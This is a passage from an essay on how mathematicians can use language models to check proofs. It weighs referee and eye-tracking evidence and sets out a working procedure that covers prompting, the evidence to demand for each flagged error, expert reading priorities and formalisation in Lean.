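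But the referees also found that errors in these solutions tended to come at the hardest step, so an expert can learn to look there first. The argument that errors could be anywhere gives no reason to expect this pattern. The pattern may partly reflect where referees look, since a tired referee could easily miss an occasional slip in a routine passage, and nobody knows how many such slips remain.

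Eye-movement studies weaken another part of the argument, the claim that mathematicians read for the overall idea. That claim rests largely on what mathematicians say in interviews. Some of Weber's participants described reading this way, but none of them did so while he observed them. *Watching mathematicians read mathematics* followed experts through whole research papers and found no evidence of skimming. Tanswell and Berg acknowledge that some eye-tracking evidence also suggests mathematicians don't skim. Mathematicians who read line by line are less likely to miss errors in routine passages, although they can still look at a line without noticing what is wrong with it.

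The point about deviant concepts matters less for finding errors than for the philosophy of proof. Tanswell and Berg allow that someone could be almost completely certain of a model's output and still lack mathematical justification, but an author deciding where to look in a draft only needs the model to be probably right. Tanswell and Berg's argument also concerns proofs that a model wrote. If a person wrote the proof and a model looks for mistakes, the person is still doing the thinking, so the arrangement is closer to a centaur, a person assisted by a machine. It becomes a reverse centaur if the person comes to rely on reports that find no errors.

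Users' reports mostly support Tanswell and Berg's view of the effort involved. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026), which presents a counterexample that researchers found with models, says that the work shifted from producing arguments to verifying them. In *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, the vice president of publications at SIAM, a society for applied mathematics, writes that editors and referees must work harder to detect poor scholarship in carelessly validated AI-assisted papers. First Proof changed its scoring in a way that reflects this effort. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a wrong solution in the third batch could score below zero, while a blank answer or an admitted partial result scored zero for correctness.

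### Experts with and without a model's help

Nobody seems to have published a controlled study of whether a model's report helps experts check proofs better. The closest is *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (2026), which studied a different task. Seven people translated proofs into a formal language, sometimes with AI tools and sometimes without. Over 41 trials, the tools had no significant effect on time, but the uncertainty was so wide that they could have saved or added a lot of it.

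The reviewers in the Ramanujan Challenge read model-written summaries and paid special attention to the issues flagged in them, but still evaluated each proof in full. No group of reviewers worked without the summaries, so the results can't show whether the summaries made reviewers faster or more accurate. The summaries also complicate the comparison between the models and the experts, because the experts had seen model-written criticism before giving the verdicts that served as the standard.

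A useful experiment would give referees proofs with known errors, some with a model's report and some without. The most informative cases would be those where the report misses the error. If referees with a clean report found fewer of these errors than referees with no report, the report would be making their checking worse, which a benchmark that tests only models can't detect.

### A working procedure

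Without such an experiment, a procedure has to be based on what models and experts are each known to do well. The author should first give the model the full statement, the definitions, and the exact text of any specialised theorem that the proof cites, because a checker can't recognise a wrong definition if it has never seen the right one. *TCSAlgBench* uses a separate stage to compare cited statements with their sources before three runs of GPT-5.5 judge the proof. For proofs accompanied by code, Sorani and colleagues had models summarise the proof and the code separately, so that ideas from one would not influence the reading of the other, and only then compared the two.

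A model given a reference proof may mistake a harmless omission for an error. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts reviewed 29 errors that a model had flagged in other model-written proofs and confirmed 26. In the false alarms, the model had compared a correct proof with a fuller human one and treated the omission of one case, the cube, as a mistake. A marking scheme can also make a model too generous, so it's sensible to run the first check without a reference proof or a marking scheme.

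The check should be run in a new conversation, preferably with a model that did not help write the proof, and repeated with several different instructions, including one that asks for counterexamples to the theorem itself. Anyone who checks many proofs in one field can also test the model on a few dozen proofs from that field that are already known to be correct or incorrect. This gives rough values of s and c for that field, which can replace the benchmark's.

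Each suspected error the model reports should come with evidence that an expert can check without rereading the whole proof. The evidence needed depends on the kind of error suspected.

| Complaint | Evidence to demand | What the expert does |
|---|---|---|
| A statement is false | A specific counterexample | Tries it on the statement as printed |
| A theorem does not apply | The quoted step, the theorem's exact wording and the condition that fails | Compares the step with the source |
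| A calculation is wrong | The quoted line and a corrected version | Recalculates, by computer if it is long |
| A reason is missing | The exact claim that needs one, and where the proof uses it | Tries to supply the reason, or asks the author |

The first three kinds of complaint are usually quick to settle. Complaints about missing reasons take longer and are the most likely to be false alarms, but they can't all be left until last, because gaps were also the most common flaw in the proofs that GPT-5.5 wrongly accepted. An expert can sort them by how much depends on the claim, so that a missing reason in a lemma essential to the theorem gets resolved first, while one in a remark can wait.

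An expert should read some parts of a proof whatever the model reports. The statement and definitions come first, because a proof can be free of errors but prove something else. Next is the hardest step, which an expert can often find by asking what makes the problem difficult and where the proof deals with it. If that place contains only a citation or the word "standard", the expert should open the cited source and check the conditions. The expert should also read the places where the proof joins separate pieces, since each piece can pass a check even if they don't fit together. Ideally, the expert reads all these parts before opening the model's report. Nobody has shown that the order matters, but reading them first takes no extra work.

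Checking a random sample of steps gives weak evidence that a proof is correct. An expert who checks 30 random steps and finds no error can conclude only that fewer than about 10% of the steps are wrong, and one wrong step is enough to invalidate a proof. Long calculations are better checked with a computer algebra program, because people are bad at spotting errors when they reread them.

An author who revises in response to a model's flags should know when to stop. *All Quiet on the AI Front* (2026) describes a summer research programme for undergraduates in Duluth that put student papers through a round of AI editing before people read them. In at least one case the model found a gap that might have taken a human reader several weeks to find. Some students, however, kept making the suggested changes until the model reported no errors. A clean report obtained this way is weak evidence that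 the paper is correct, so the final check should use a different model, and a person should still read the result.

Formalising a proof in Lean is worth the effort when much later work will rely on the theorem, or when the proof has more cases or calculation than anyone will read carefully. It helps if Lean's library already contains the definitions. A person still has to do some reading, but it can be light. Sorani and colleagues' Lean reviewer worked without the models' summaries because the task was easier. Formalisation is less worthwhile when the paper introduces many new concepts, or when readers mainly want the written method, which the formal proof may not follow. Formalising only one disputed lemma and leaving the rest in prose takes less work.

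The person who signs off on a proof should be able to say which parts they have read. *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps* (2026), a preprint about a random process on rotation matrices, is a good example of doing this honestly. Its author developed the proof with GPT-5.6 Sol and treated agreement among AI agents as a reason for further checking, not as proof. The author calls the preprint a preliminary report and states that nobody has yet rederived every long argument by hand. The author also takes responsibility for the contents, cites no AI system as an authority for any claim, and promises to record corrections and the progress of human checking in later versions.
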